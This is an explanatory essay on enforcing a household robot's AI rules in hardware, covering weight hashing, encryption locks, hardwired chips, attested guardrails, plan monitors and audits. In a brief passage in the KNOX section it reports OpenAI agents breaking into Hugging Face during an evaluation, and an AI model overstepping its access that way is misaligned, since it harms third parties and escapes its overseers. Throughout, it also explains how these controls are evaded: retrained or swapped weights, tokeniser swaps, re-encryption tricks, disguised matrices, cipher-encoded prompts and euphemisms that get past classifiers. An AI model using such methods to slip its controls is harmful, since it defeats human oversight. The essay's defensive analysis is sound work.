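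Someone with access to the weights could also change what the labels mean by fine-tuning the model further on harmful text labelled "good". The device would still ban the "bad" token, but this would no longer prevent harmful answers.

GPT-6 Astra, a large commercial model, now has a behaviour setting of this general kind. OpenAI trained it so that it can refuse more strictly when OpenAI has flagged a user as high-risk. It was also trained to apply tighter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18.

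### The same method as a backdoor

The secret phrase works like a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model by adding examples that contain a trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues adapted their method from these attacks, which can succeed by altering about 1% of the training data. They replaced the attacker's harmful response with a refusal and otherwise kept the procedure.

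Whoever chooses the phrase and the training examples therefore controls what the model does when the phrase appears. A dishonest employee of the robot's maker could train the model to unlock the front door in response to a second phrase. A burglar could then say that phrase outside the house. The prompt check would pass because the phrase arrives as user text, and a check on the weights would pass if the company had approved the model without noticing the hidden trigger. The company could not rely on testing the robot before approval, because some hidden triggers cannot be found that way.

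Control tokens are even easier to reverse. A model that has learned to label bad text can also produce it on demand, so someone who replaced "bad" with "good" on the list of banned tokens would make the model write only sentences it labels bad. The list therefore needs the same protection against changes as the approved prompt. For abilities that no household needs, the maker might do better to remove the text that teaches them from the training data, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable overall, because changing the list could not then restore those abilities as easily.

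## Fixing the model's weights in the device

An approved prompt does little to control a robot's behaviour if the owner can swap in a retrained model. To prevent this, the maker can have the robot check the weights' hash, make the weights depend on a secret inside the robot, or build them into a chip that nobody can rewrite.

### Checking the hash of the weights

The prompt takes up 1,800 bytes and the model 16 gigabytes, so hashing the model takes much longer. If a processor core hashes one gigabyte a second, which is a reasonable assumption for current hardware, it needs 16 seconds. The robot can shorten this by dividing the file into one-megabyte blocks and sharing them among several cores:

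1. At the factory, the maker hashes each of the 16,000 blocks. The list of hashes is about half a megabyte long, and the maker burns the hash of this list into the fuses.
2. At start-up, the robot hashes its copy of the list and compares the result with the fuses.
3. It copies each block into protected memory, hashes the copy and compares the result with the list.
4. If any block fails, the robot stops before running the model.

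Four cores could finish in four seconds, provided the disk supplied the data fast enough.

Checking a random sample of blocks would be faster still, but small changes to a model can have large effects. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post that reviews research on locked models, describes an experiment on image-recognition networks with hundreds of thousands to millions of weights. Researchers cut the networks' accuracy by more than 80% by altering only 23 to 48 weights. Breaking a network is easier than teaching it a chosen behaviour, so this doesn't prove that a few changes could make the robot open the door. But if an attacker could do that by changing a single block, a check of 100 random blocks would miss the change 99.4% of the time.

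The list also has to cover the other files the model depends on, such as the tokeniser, which converts each piece of text into a number before the model processes it. If someone swapped the numbers for "never" and "always", the instruction "never unlock the front door for a stranger" would reach the model as "always unlock the front door for a stranger", even though the prompt and the weights would still pass their checks. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of threats to models on local devices, recommends that each device have an approved manifest describing the model, the preprocessing, the software that runs the model and the settings of the AI chip.

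According to the same survey, a correct hash shows only that the weights were correct when they were hashed, and a correct model on the disk doesn't prove that a later answer came from it. The robot can't rehash all the weights each time it uses them, since this would add 16 seconds to every token. It could recheck them in the background, but with 1% of one core's time, a full pass would take about 27 minutes, long enough for someone to alter the weights, open the door and restore the originals. The robot therefore has to keep the weights in protected memory after checking them.

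A hash check also doesn't stop the owner from copying the weights to another computer, retraining them and running the result there. The robot would not load the retrained model, so it could not control the robot's arms or door lock, but the owner could still ask the model how to make a toxic gas.

### Weights that need a secret

Encrypting the weights can make a copied file useless. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design in which the factory burns a different private key into the fuses of each chip. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one chip, running one application, can recover it. A circuit decrypts the weights as they stream into the part of the chip that does the model's arithmetic, and a hardware barrier stops the main processor from reading them. The smallest private key in this design is 2,048 bits, which would fill the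 robot's write-once memory.

Encryption hides the weights but doesn't necessarily detect changes to them. *Tessera* uses a common method called counter mode, which combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits. A bit of the data flips wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose the robot's model is a public one such as Llama 3.1 8B. The owner can download the original weights and compare them with the encrypted file to work out the whole stream. They can then encrypt a replacement model without ever learning the key:

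new file = encrypted file ⊕ original weights ⊕ replacement weights

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the corresponding input bits are 1. The robot would decrypt the new file into the owner's model. A hash check on the weights prevents this, so the maker needs one even if the weights are encrypted.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores ways to tie a model to a device without special cryptographic hardware. It assumes an attacker who has the locked weights and knows the model's structure, but doesn't have an authorised device. In a "hard lock", the software measures a physical property of the device and uses this fingerprint as a key to encrypt or shuffle the weights. Clifford and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a small network that sorted images into ten categories. Its accuracy was 95.4%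 with the right fingerprint and 10%, the same as random guessing, with any other.

The security of a hard lock depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess. One fingerprint that Clifford and colleagues tried is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip takes to do a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At 2.7 seconds per guess, the slowest rate they measured, an attacker with one processor core would try them all in 33 days, and one with 1,000 cores in 47 minutes. Some different graphics cards built on the same chip also share a fingerprint, so an attacker could buy a matching card.

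A much stronger fingerprint is the pattern of ones and zeros that a chip's memory cells settle into when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern vary from chip to chip, and it provides more than 256 bits. However, Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that using it on graphics chips requires firmware support that is currently missing. Unlocking time also grows in proportion to the number of weights. The robot's model has roughly 800 times as many weights as ResNet18, so their unoptimised code would need 4 to 36 minutes of processor time at every start-up.

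Clifford and colleagues also tested soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Some AI chips save time by skipping weights that are zero, and developers prepare a model for them by setting its least important weights to zero. The researchers trained models to work at one proportion of zeros and fail at another, by minimising:

L(authorised) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised))²

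Here *L* measures the model's errors, *ε* is a high target for errors in the unauthorised setting, and *λ* controls how much that target matters. In one test, accuracy was 93% in the authorised setting and about 10% in the unauthorised one. In some cases, but not all, attackers with training data could recover most of the lost accuracy with about five passes through the data. They could also imitate the authorised hardware in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights.

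The robot's owner could get past any of these locks before long. Clifford and colleagues state that their mechanisms don't provide security on their own, and they exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware from their threat model. The owner has such access, and could run the fingerprinting program on the robot unless verified start-up prevented it.

Other researchers put the secret into the model's calculations. In HPNN, a 2020 method, a secret bit for each neuron determines whether the hardware reverses the sign of that neuron's input. The wrong key cut accuracy by 70 to 80 percentage points, but according to *Preventing AI Misuse*, an attacker could easily restore the accuracy by fine-tuning the model on a small part of the original data. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* reports a later attack that recovered information about the key from the model's structure, weights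 and answers to queries, without reading the key from the chip. *LLA* (2025) applies a similar idea to generative models, using a key to control how the hardware shuffles intermediate values inside each layer, so a chip with the right key acts as a licence to use the model.

These methods protect a company's investment by making the model work only on approved devices. A behavioural lock needs the reverse, a device that works only with an approved model. Keeping the weights secret still helps if the maker trained its own model, because the owner then can't extract and retrain them, but it helps very little if the robot uses a model that anyone can download.

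*AI Security Priorities* argues that today's protected environments are not strong enough for the most valuable models, because those environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The paper proposes a module that would do all of a model's computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, run no general-purpose software, and accept only a few kinds of request.

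### Weights built into the chip

Building the weights into a chip removes the file that an owner could replace. In February 2026, the Toronto startup Taalas unveiled HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. Bajic's company announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reports that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competing system. CNX Software tried the online demonstration and got 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions (*Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s*, 2026).

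Taalas built the chip for speed and low cost, and its permanence is a side effect. An ordinary computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor for every token, while a chip like HC1 holds them next to the circuits that use them. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives an example of turning a weight into wiring, which leaves no stored number to overwrite. A circuit that can multiply by any weight takes about 250 logic gates. If the weight is always 0.375, the chip can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Dividing a binary number by four or eight only requires connecting its wires to different positions, so the whole multiplication takes 16 gates.

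Fitting a whole model on a chip is difficult. According to *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 7 billion weights would take up more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon with conventional methods. Designers therefore store each weight in fewer bits. *BitROM* and *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits 8 billion weights of two bits each into a chip design of 504 square millimetres.

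| Design | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 and 6 | 17,000 | Manufactured |
| ROMA | Llama 3 8B | 2 | Up to 24,100 | Design |
| TOM | BitNet 2B | About 1.6 | 3,306 | Design |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Llama 2 7B | 4 | 10–20 with an ordinary processor | Design |

Using fewer bits per weight can make a model worse. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality in HC1 and says the next generation of chips will use a standard four-bit format to address this. The robot's maker would have to test how well the reduced model follows the approved prompt before ordering chips, since results from the 16-bit version might not apply to it.

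Power is another constraint. Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server for HC1, far more than a household robot could supply. ROMA's design would use 33 watts, and TOM's would use about five.

The price might be acceptable for a mass-produced robot. Li estimates that chips for a model with 7 billion weights would cost $190 per device in a run of 100,000, including a share of the mask costs. This assumes efficient wiring. A more cautious estimate doubles the silicon area and comes to around $350 per device, excluding masks.

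Larger models are much more expensive to start producing. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that wiring in a model with 120 billion weights would require at least $6 billion of masks. It proposes storing the weights in the metal wiring above the transistors, so most of the masks can be the same for every chip. This would cut the cost by a factor of 112, to about $54 million.

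A chip with fixed weights can't receive a corrected model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, and CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's 100 or more layers need to change. But if the robot's model turned out to obey strangers, the maker would still have to replace the chip in every robot it had sold. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to combine Taalas's chips with its own GPUs, so the technology may soon become more widely available.

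Fixing the weights also leaves some of the model's behaviour open to change. In Li's design, an ordinary processor outside the chip chooses each token and stores the context (the record of the conversation so far). At every layer, it also works out which parts of the context matter and sends the result back to the chip. Software on that processor could alter these results and so change the model's behaviour without changing any weights. The robot would still need verified start-up for the processor, and the arms and door lock would have to reject commands from any other computer the owner connected to them.

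### Writable add-ons

Most of these designs leave room for small changes through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. This is a set of extra weights that adjusts a model's calculations without altering the original weights. For an input *x*, the fixed weights *W* would normally produce *Wx*. With an adapter, the layer produces:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

*A* reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and *B* expands this list back to full size. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter that reduces the input to 16 numbers has 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

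HC1, ROMA, TOM and BitROM support adapters. Wang and colleagues use them to teach a fixed model new tasks, such as summarising email. Guan and colleagues also want to use them to correct errors in the fixed model and defects in the chip. An adapter's output is added to that of the fixed weights and can counteract it, so an adapter can also introduce errors. Adapters are a standard way to fine-tune a model, and a little fine-tuning can undo its safety training. The maker should therefore assume that an owner who could install any adapter could make the robot ignore its prompt.

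*AI baked into silicon*, a commentary on these chips, argues that tampering with a chip's writable memory would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model, but possible for someone with enough resources. It also argues that a working method would spread, but points out that people can't copy chips the way they copy files, so anyone who wanted to misuse the altered model would need their own chip.

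The maker can close this opening by checking the adapter's hash or signature before the chip loads it. The check is quick because adapters are small. ROMA's adapters and conversation context share 288 megabytes of writable memory, which a core hashing a gigabyte a second could check in 0.3 seconds. A maker that never plans to update the model could order a chip without adapter memory. Li suggests a different compromise, keeping 30% to 40% of the weights in rewritable memory, which would be riskier for the robot.

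The maker should also avoid putting the robot's safety training into an adapter. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) explains that a model remains usable without its adapter, so an owner could delete the safety training and keep a working robot. The paper's own method uses a small set of the model's most influential weights as the key, and the model loses its accuracy without them. These weights stay in a protected environment, and authorised updates change only them. The paper leaves extending the method to large language models for future work.

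*LoREnc* (2026) encrypts both the adapters and part of the main model. The scheme is designed to resist attempts to rebuild the missing weights through fine-tuning or analysis. Its threat model assumes that the keys stay secret and excludes physical attacks.

### Scrambling the weights with a rules document

Hendricks (2025), in *The Silicon Accord*, a self-published proposal, tries to bind a model's weights to a written constitution. The document sets out principles for relations between people and AI, including one that gives priority to preserving human life. Hendricks hashes the text with SHA-256 and uses the hash as the starting value for a program that shuffles the weights:

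stored weights = P(weights, hash of the constitution)

A computer needs the same hash to put the weights back in order, so changing one comma in the constitution would leave them scrambled. The weights stay shuffled in the GPU's main memory to make theft harder, and the GPU puts them in order only for the instant it needs them.

The shuffling resembles one of Clifford and colleagues' hard locks, in which a network with wrongly ordered weights did no better than chance. But their lock depends on a fingerprint the attacker doesn't have, while Hendricks's constitution describes itself as "publicly accessible". Anyone can therefore get around the scheme:

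1. Download the constitution and compute its hash.
2. Use the hash to put the stored weights back in order.
3. Retrain the model to ignore the constitution.
4. Shuffle the new weights with the same hash.

The altered model will load normally, because the constitution hasn't changed. Keeping the ordered weights out of the GPU's memory doesn't help, since the attacker can reconstruct them from the stored file. If the constitution were secret, its hash could serve as a key, but then the public couldn't read it.

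A more basic problem is that shuffling a model's weights doesn't teach it anything. The constitution supplies only a number, so any other text would work equally well. Someone could shuffle a harmful model's weights with the hash of a benevolent constitution, and the model would behave exactly as before. The scheme does ensure that the model stops working if the text changes, but the robot could do the same by storing one hash of both the prompt and the weights, which would also detect changes to the weights.

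### GPUs that load only certified models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, would extend the check from one product to AI chips in general. A GPU would refuse to load a model without a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The proposal targets powerful models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers can't monitor how people use them. The author suggests putting the check in CUDA, the software that lets programs run on NVIDIA's GPUs. New GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, so their users couldn't avoid the check by keeping an old version.

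The author compares this to the certificates that browsers use to set up encrypted connections to websites. An authority can usually issue one after confirming only that the applicant controls the web address, without judging whether the site is honest. Certifying that a model is safe would be much harder, and the author acknowledges that nobody has a conclusive test. Instead, the GPU could accept only the original versions of published models, on the assumption that their developers had included reasonable safeguards. That would block retrained copies, but it would also approve any original model that was dangerous.

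The substitute would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless models they had modified themselves. To avoid this, the author proposes applying the rule only to models above a certain level of capability. Someone would then have to measure each model's capability, and the GPU would need a way to verify that an uncertified model was below the limit.

NVIDIA has little commercial reason to cooperate, since the check would restrict what its customers could do with its products. The author considers this and the lack of industry agreement bigger obstacles than the technology, and has built a demonstration using AMD's SEV-SNP, the kind of protected environment for which Shen and Qin forged attestations on AMD's Milan processors. A certificate check would therefore be only as reliable as the hardware it depends on.

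The GPU would also have to recognise a model when it received one. Language models mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and so do weather simulations and many engineering programs. A user could present the weights as ordinary scientific data. They could also disguise a well-known model by choosing a random matrix *R* that has an inverse, and using the fact that:

(WR)(R⁻¹x) = Wx

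The GPU would receive *WR* and *R*⁻¹*x*. Neither would resemble the original weights or input, but their product would still be *Wx*, the correct result. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse every uncertified calculation, including most scientific work.

That restriction is practical for a household robot, because its computer has only one job. The maker can approve one model and one program to run it, and block everything else. Because the maker controls the product, it also doesn't need to persuade a chip company's other customers to accept the rule. But the lack of a conclusive safety test affects the robot just as much, since the stored hash can show only that the maker approved the model, not that it is safe.

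## Checking outputs and actions inside protected hardware

Even with an approved prompt and approved weights, the robot's model can explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, or it can send an unlock command to the front door. The maker can add a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks the model's output before it reaches a person, a motor or the lock. A check on the unlock command works however the attacker words the request, unlike a blocklist of prompts.

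The guardrail needs as much protection as the prompt. The robot's maker can put the guardrail's hash on the approved list and have the lock accept only commands that the guardrail has signed. Someone who uses an AI agent over the internet doesn't control the machine it runs on, so they need an attestation to know whether a guardrail ran.

### Proof that a checker ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system for this situation. A developer offers an agent, such as a chatbot on Telegram, and claims that a guardrail checks its answers. The developer may have misconfigured the guardrail or left it out, and won't let outsiders inspect the agent because its system prompt is a trade secret. The system works as follows:

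1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program whose source code is also public. Everything the agent receives or produces passes through the wrapper.
2. A protected environment loads the wrapper and computes its hash, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. The agent answers a user's message under the guardrail's control. The wrapper hashes the message and the answer together, and the hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
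5. The user checks that the signature comes from the hardware vendor, that the measurement matches the public source code, and that the other hash matches the message and the answer.

The researchers built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment for cloud servers, using an open-source agent called OpenClaw. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification failed in every trial, as it should if the hashes and signatures are sound, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

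The agent and guardrail took about 34% longer to run in the protected environment. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because all the guardrail's software has to stay in memory. A robot maker would instead pay once for the extra memory.

The proof has several gaps. In the experiments, the wrapper called a guardrail model hosted by an outside service over the internet. The attestation can show which service the wrapper called, but not which weights that service used. The robot could avoid this problem by running the guardrail itself. Also, an agent that can execute commands inside the protected environment might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts there, not executable code.

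The Telegram version also signs only the answer, not the user's message, so someone could show an answer with its valid proof under a different question. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. A short answer such as "Yes, that's safe" would be easier to misuse this way.

### How often guardrails are wrong

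A proof that a guardrail ran is only as useful as the guardrail. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on conversations from a dataset called ToxicChat. Its F1 score on unsafe content was 0.56. This score combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

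A perfect guardrail has an F1 of 1. If 10% of the items are unsafe, a guardrail that flags everything has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of only 0.18. Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. For every 100 unsafe items, it caught 54 and flagged about 38 harmless ones.

ToxicChat is a difficult test for this model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports a similar F1 of 53.8% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat prompts, but an average of 76.2% across six datasets. The best newer guardrail in that comparison reached 82.8% on ToxicChat.

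In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, the reasoning that models write before answering, and final answers. Their 5,000 examples include many attacks. Three large models labelled each item as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people reviewed the items for which no model in the majority could quote supporting evidence.

| Guardrail | Weights | F1 on prompts | F1 on final answers |
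|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.2% | 81.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Average of all 18 | | 75.8% | 70.5% |

The small version of YuFeng-XGuard would suit the robot. It takes up 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while Llama Guard 3 performs worse and needs as much memory as the robot's own model.

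Even the large YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. At that rate, a robot that gave 200 harmless answers a day would suppress about 30 of them, although ordinary household conversation would probably cause fewer false alarms than a test full of attacks. Attackers can also make the guardrail much less accurate by writing their requests in a simple cipher or encoding, which reduced its F1 on final answers to 35.2%.

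A dishonest developer can also exploit the guardrail in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, which has to be public so that users know what the measurement stands for. The developer can test it in private until they find harmful answers that it lets through, then write a system prompt that makes the agent give such answers. The researchers point out that a financial news agent could mislead its users and still present a valid proof. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety, and recommend that users insist on guardrails that have held up in public tests.

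Companies can make a guardrail harder to study by keeping it on their own servers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the model's answers without the user's question. Attackers got around it by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answers look harmless. The researchers replaced it with a checker that reads the question and answer together as the model writes. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the earlier system.

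The final version first runs a test on the model's internal numbers that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a check that takes more. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These results don't carry over directly to the robot. Anthropic's checker covers a narrow range of subjects, whereas a household robot can cause harm in many ordinary ways. The robot's guardrail would also be in the owner's home, and an owner who managed to copy it could test attacks against it without limit, just as a dishonest developer can with a public guardrail. But the robot could use the same kind of test on its model's internal numbers, which adds almost no computation because the model produces those numbers anyway.

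### Checking each action against a plan

*KNOX* compares most of an agent's actions with a plan made in advance and relies less on judging text. Duddu, Caulfield and He designed it as a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which regulators can observe an AI system before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one such sandbox. The agent runs in protected environments on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, so regulators can check its behaviour without seeing the weights.

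Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file called report.csv and email the result to an auditor:

1. A model called the planner reads only the user's request. It lists the expected tool calls in order, with details such as the auditor's address, and the software hashes each call.
2. The software adds the permissions that these tools need. They include the allowed system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, for example. It also adds stop conditions, such as a maximum of eight turns. The protected environment signs the complete list, called the policy manifest.
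3. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. Only the executor reads outside material, so instructions hidden in that material can't affect the plan.
4. Before each action, a program called the monitor hashes the proposed tool call and compares it with the next call in the plan. If they match, the tool runs. If not, the monitor blocks the call.

If report.csv contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to a competitor, the executor may try to follow it. But the competitor's address changes the hash, so the monitor blocks the email.

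The monitor can't observe what happens inside a running tool. An attacker who took control of a tool could make system calls directly, so the operating system also filters these calls based on the manifest. If the plan doesn't use a terminal, for example, the filter stops the executor from starting other programs. The filter can also block all network connections for tasks that don't need them. Duddu and colleagues suggest this as a defence against incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The attestation covers the list of permitted calls but doesn't directly prove that the software installed the filter, which the researchers leave for future work.

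The monitor also keeps a log of every action, including the blocked ones. It links the entries into a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

Here *mᵢ* is the hash of entry *i*, and *cᵢ* is the hash of the chain up to that entry. Changing, deleting or reordering any entry changes the final hash. Anyone could compute a consistent chain for an invented log, so the hardware signs the final hash and a hash that records how the entries fit together. A regulator can then recompute the chain and compare each action with the manifest without access to the machine.

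### What KNOX caught

The researchers tested *KNOX* with 333 simulated tools from 40 services, such as Gmail and GitHub. They used three models in turn as the executor, each with 8 to 14 billion weights. The legal tests used GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

| Rule | How the system decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
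| The tool call is the next one in the plan | Compares hashes | 100% | 100% |
| The system call is on the list | Checks the list | 100% | 100% |
| The agent stops at a time or resource limit | Checks a fixed condition | 100% | 100% |
| Sharing personal data is lawful | Asks a language model | 82–100% | 90–96% |

The result for system calls depends on the operating system's filter. In a separate test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, because it missed about half of those that came from inside a tool. Adding the filter raised this to 100%.

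For the legal rule, the software reduces each data transfer to five facts: who sends the data, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of data it is and the terms of the transfer. For example, the law may allow a hospital to send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company. Another language model, the judge, reads these facts and the law and decides whether the transfer is legal. The judge blocked every unlawful transfer by two of the executors, but only 81.8% of those by Gemma 3 12B. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful transfers. The signed log can prove which judge made a decision, but not that the decision was right.

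Perfect scores on the exact rules don't prove that the plan was safe. The researchers assume the user is honest and attackers can tamper only with outside material. But a stranger at the front door speaks to the robot directly. If the planner treats the stranger as the user, it will put the unlock command in the plan, and every later check will pass. So the robot would have to work out who is speaking before making a plan.

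Exact plans are also hard to follow in a house. If someone asks for a clean mug, the planner can't specify which one until the robot has looked in the cupboard. The robot could replan after looking, but then a note left in the cupboard could influence the new plan. Duddu and colleagues accept that their monitor will block some harmless actions, because a regulator mainly needs to know how often an agent departs from its plan. In a household, those blocked actions could stop the robot from finishing the job.

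The checks together added less than 0.1% to the running time with one agent and at most 0.42% with several. These figures cover only the comparisons, logging, hashing and signing. They exclude the time taken by the judge and by the planner, which needed 4.6 seconds for a single task. They also exclude the slowdown from using a protected environment, which the researchers estimated at less than 7% from earlier measurements. Their threat model excludes attacks that need physical access to the machine, and the robot's owner has that access.

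### Rules a circuit can decide

The robot's rules also differ in how much judgement they need:

| Rule | What the robot checks | Does it need judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never pushes harder than a set limit | A force sensor | No |
| The model uses only approved tools | The hash of the command | No |
| The front door stays locked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | A clock | No |
| The arm stays out of the medicine cabinet | The arm's position on a map | Only to make the map |
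| The door stays locked for strangers | A camera and the conversation | Yes |
| The robot gives no harmful advice | The text of the answer | Yes |

A simple circuit between the computer and the motors could enforce the force limit. It would compare the sensor's reading with a stored number and cut the power if the reading was too high. No wording could get around it, because the circuit doesn't process language.

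Choosing the force limit is harder. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, an international standard for industrial robots, includes pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. The standard also distinguishes between clamping, where a body part can't move away, and impact, where it can recoil. A circuit that measures only force can't detect whether the arm has hit a face or a forearm, so the maker would have to use the limit for the most sensitive part the arm might touch. That would make the robot weaker or slower than it needs to be in most situations.

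The pressure on the skin also depends on the contact area. A push of 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a tool tip of 0.1 square centimetres produces 500. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot's permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area. The circuit would therefore need data on what the robot was holding, or the maker would have to keep sharp objects out of the robot's hands.

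These thresholds also come from a standard for industry. Its scope note, published by the international standards organisation ISO (2025), singles out places where the public or non-working adults have access. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, fits a household robot better and also covers physical contact. A revised edition was in its final approval phase in June 2026.

Some systems combine a model's judgement with exact rules. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe one called SafeGate. Suppose someone tells a robot to "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". A language model first lists the possible hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person. The software matches each hazard to a template, written by people, with conditions that would prevent it. Fixed rules then decide what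 to do:

- If the robot can't prevent a severe hazard, it refuses.
- If an important fact is missing, such as the daughter's age, it asks.
- If a hazard matches no template, it waits until someone writes one.
- If none of these rules applies, it goes ahead.

Once a task is approved, the software turns the templates into conditions that must hold while the robot works. A program that solves logical constraints then checks the plan against those conditions. In tests that included 230 commands, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer unsafe or defective commands than the comparison systems and still accepted most harmless ones.

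The rules always give the same result for the same list of hazards, but a language model writes that list. If the model omits that the coffee is hot, the last rule lets the robot go ahead. RoboGuard, a system described in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), has a similar weakness. It uses a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic for the current scene, and this translation may be wrong. A simple program then checks the robot's plan exactly against the translated rules.

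The robot's maker can sometimes replace a rule that needs judgement with an exact one. If the door opened only after a signed confirmation from a household phone, a stranger couldn't talk the robot into opening it, but a paramedic couldn't get in if the owner had collapsed. The only exact rule against harmful advice is a fixed list of approved answers, so a maker that wants the robot to answer freely has to measure how often the model and its guardrail fail.

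### Proof that a model passed a test

A maker could publish a test score for one model and install another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this. An auditor sends encrypted test questions and a scoring program to a protected environment, and the developer sends the encrypted model. Neither can see the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. The protected environment runs the test, signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the record in a public log.

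When someone later uses the model, another protected environment compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the user's prompt, the model and the score.

The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, reduced to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. The model got 51.4% of the answers right on a multiple-choice knowledge test and gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, mostly because it ran on a processor without a GPU. The researchers expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times normal use.

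Speed matters little for a test that the robot's maker runs once before production. The maker could put the audited model's hash on the approved list, so that the robot would run only the model that received the published score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had been correctly audited. A robot maker could do the same if a robot injured someone.

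The method could also let a developer prove that a secret guardrail had passed an auditor's test and was running, without publishing its weights for attackers to study. Users would still have to trust the auditor's choice of test.

A test of 500 prompts can't rule out rare failures. A model that fails 0.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. A robot with that failure rate, handling 200 requests a day, would make about one serious mistake a day, even if the requests were no harder than the test prompts.

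## Updates, licences and who holds the keys

Testing before the sale will miss some faults, so the robot's maker will eventually want to change a rule in robots already in people's homes. Suppose the approved prompt forbids unlocking the front door for a stranger, and one robot keeps paramedics outside while its owner lies unconscious. If the fuses hold that prompt's hash, nobody can ever add an exception for emergencies. The maker could sign a better prompt if the fuses held a public key instead, but a thief who stole the matching private key could also sign one, and every robot would then accept an instruction to open the door for anyone.

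The maker has four designs to choose from:

| Design | Who can change the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of one prompt in the fuses | Nobody | Mistakes are permanent |
| One public key in the fuses | Whoever holds the private key | One theft or bad decision affects every robot |
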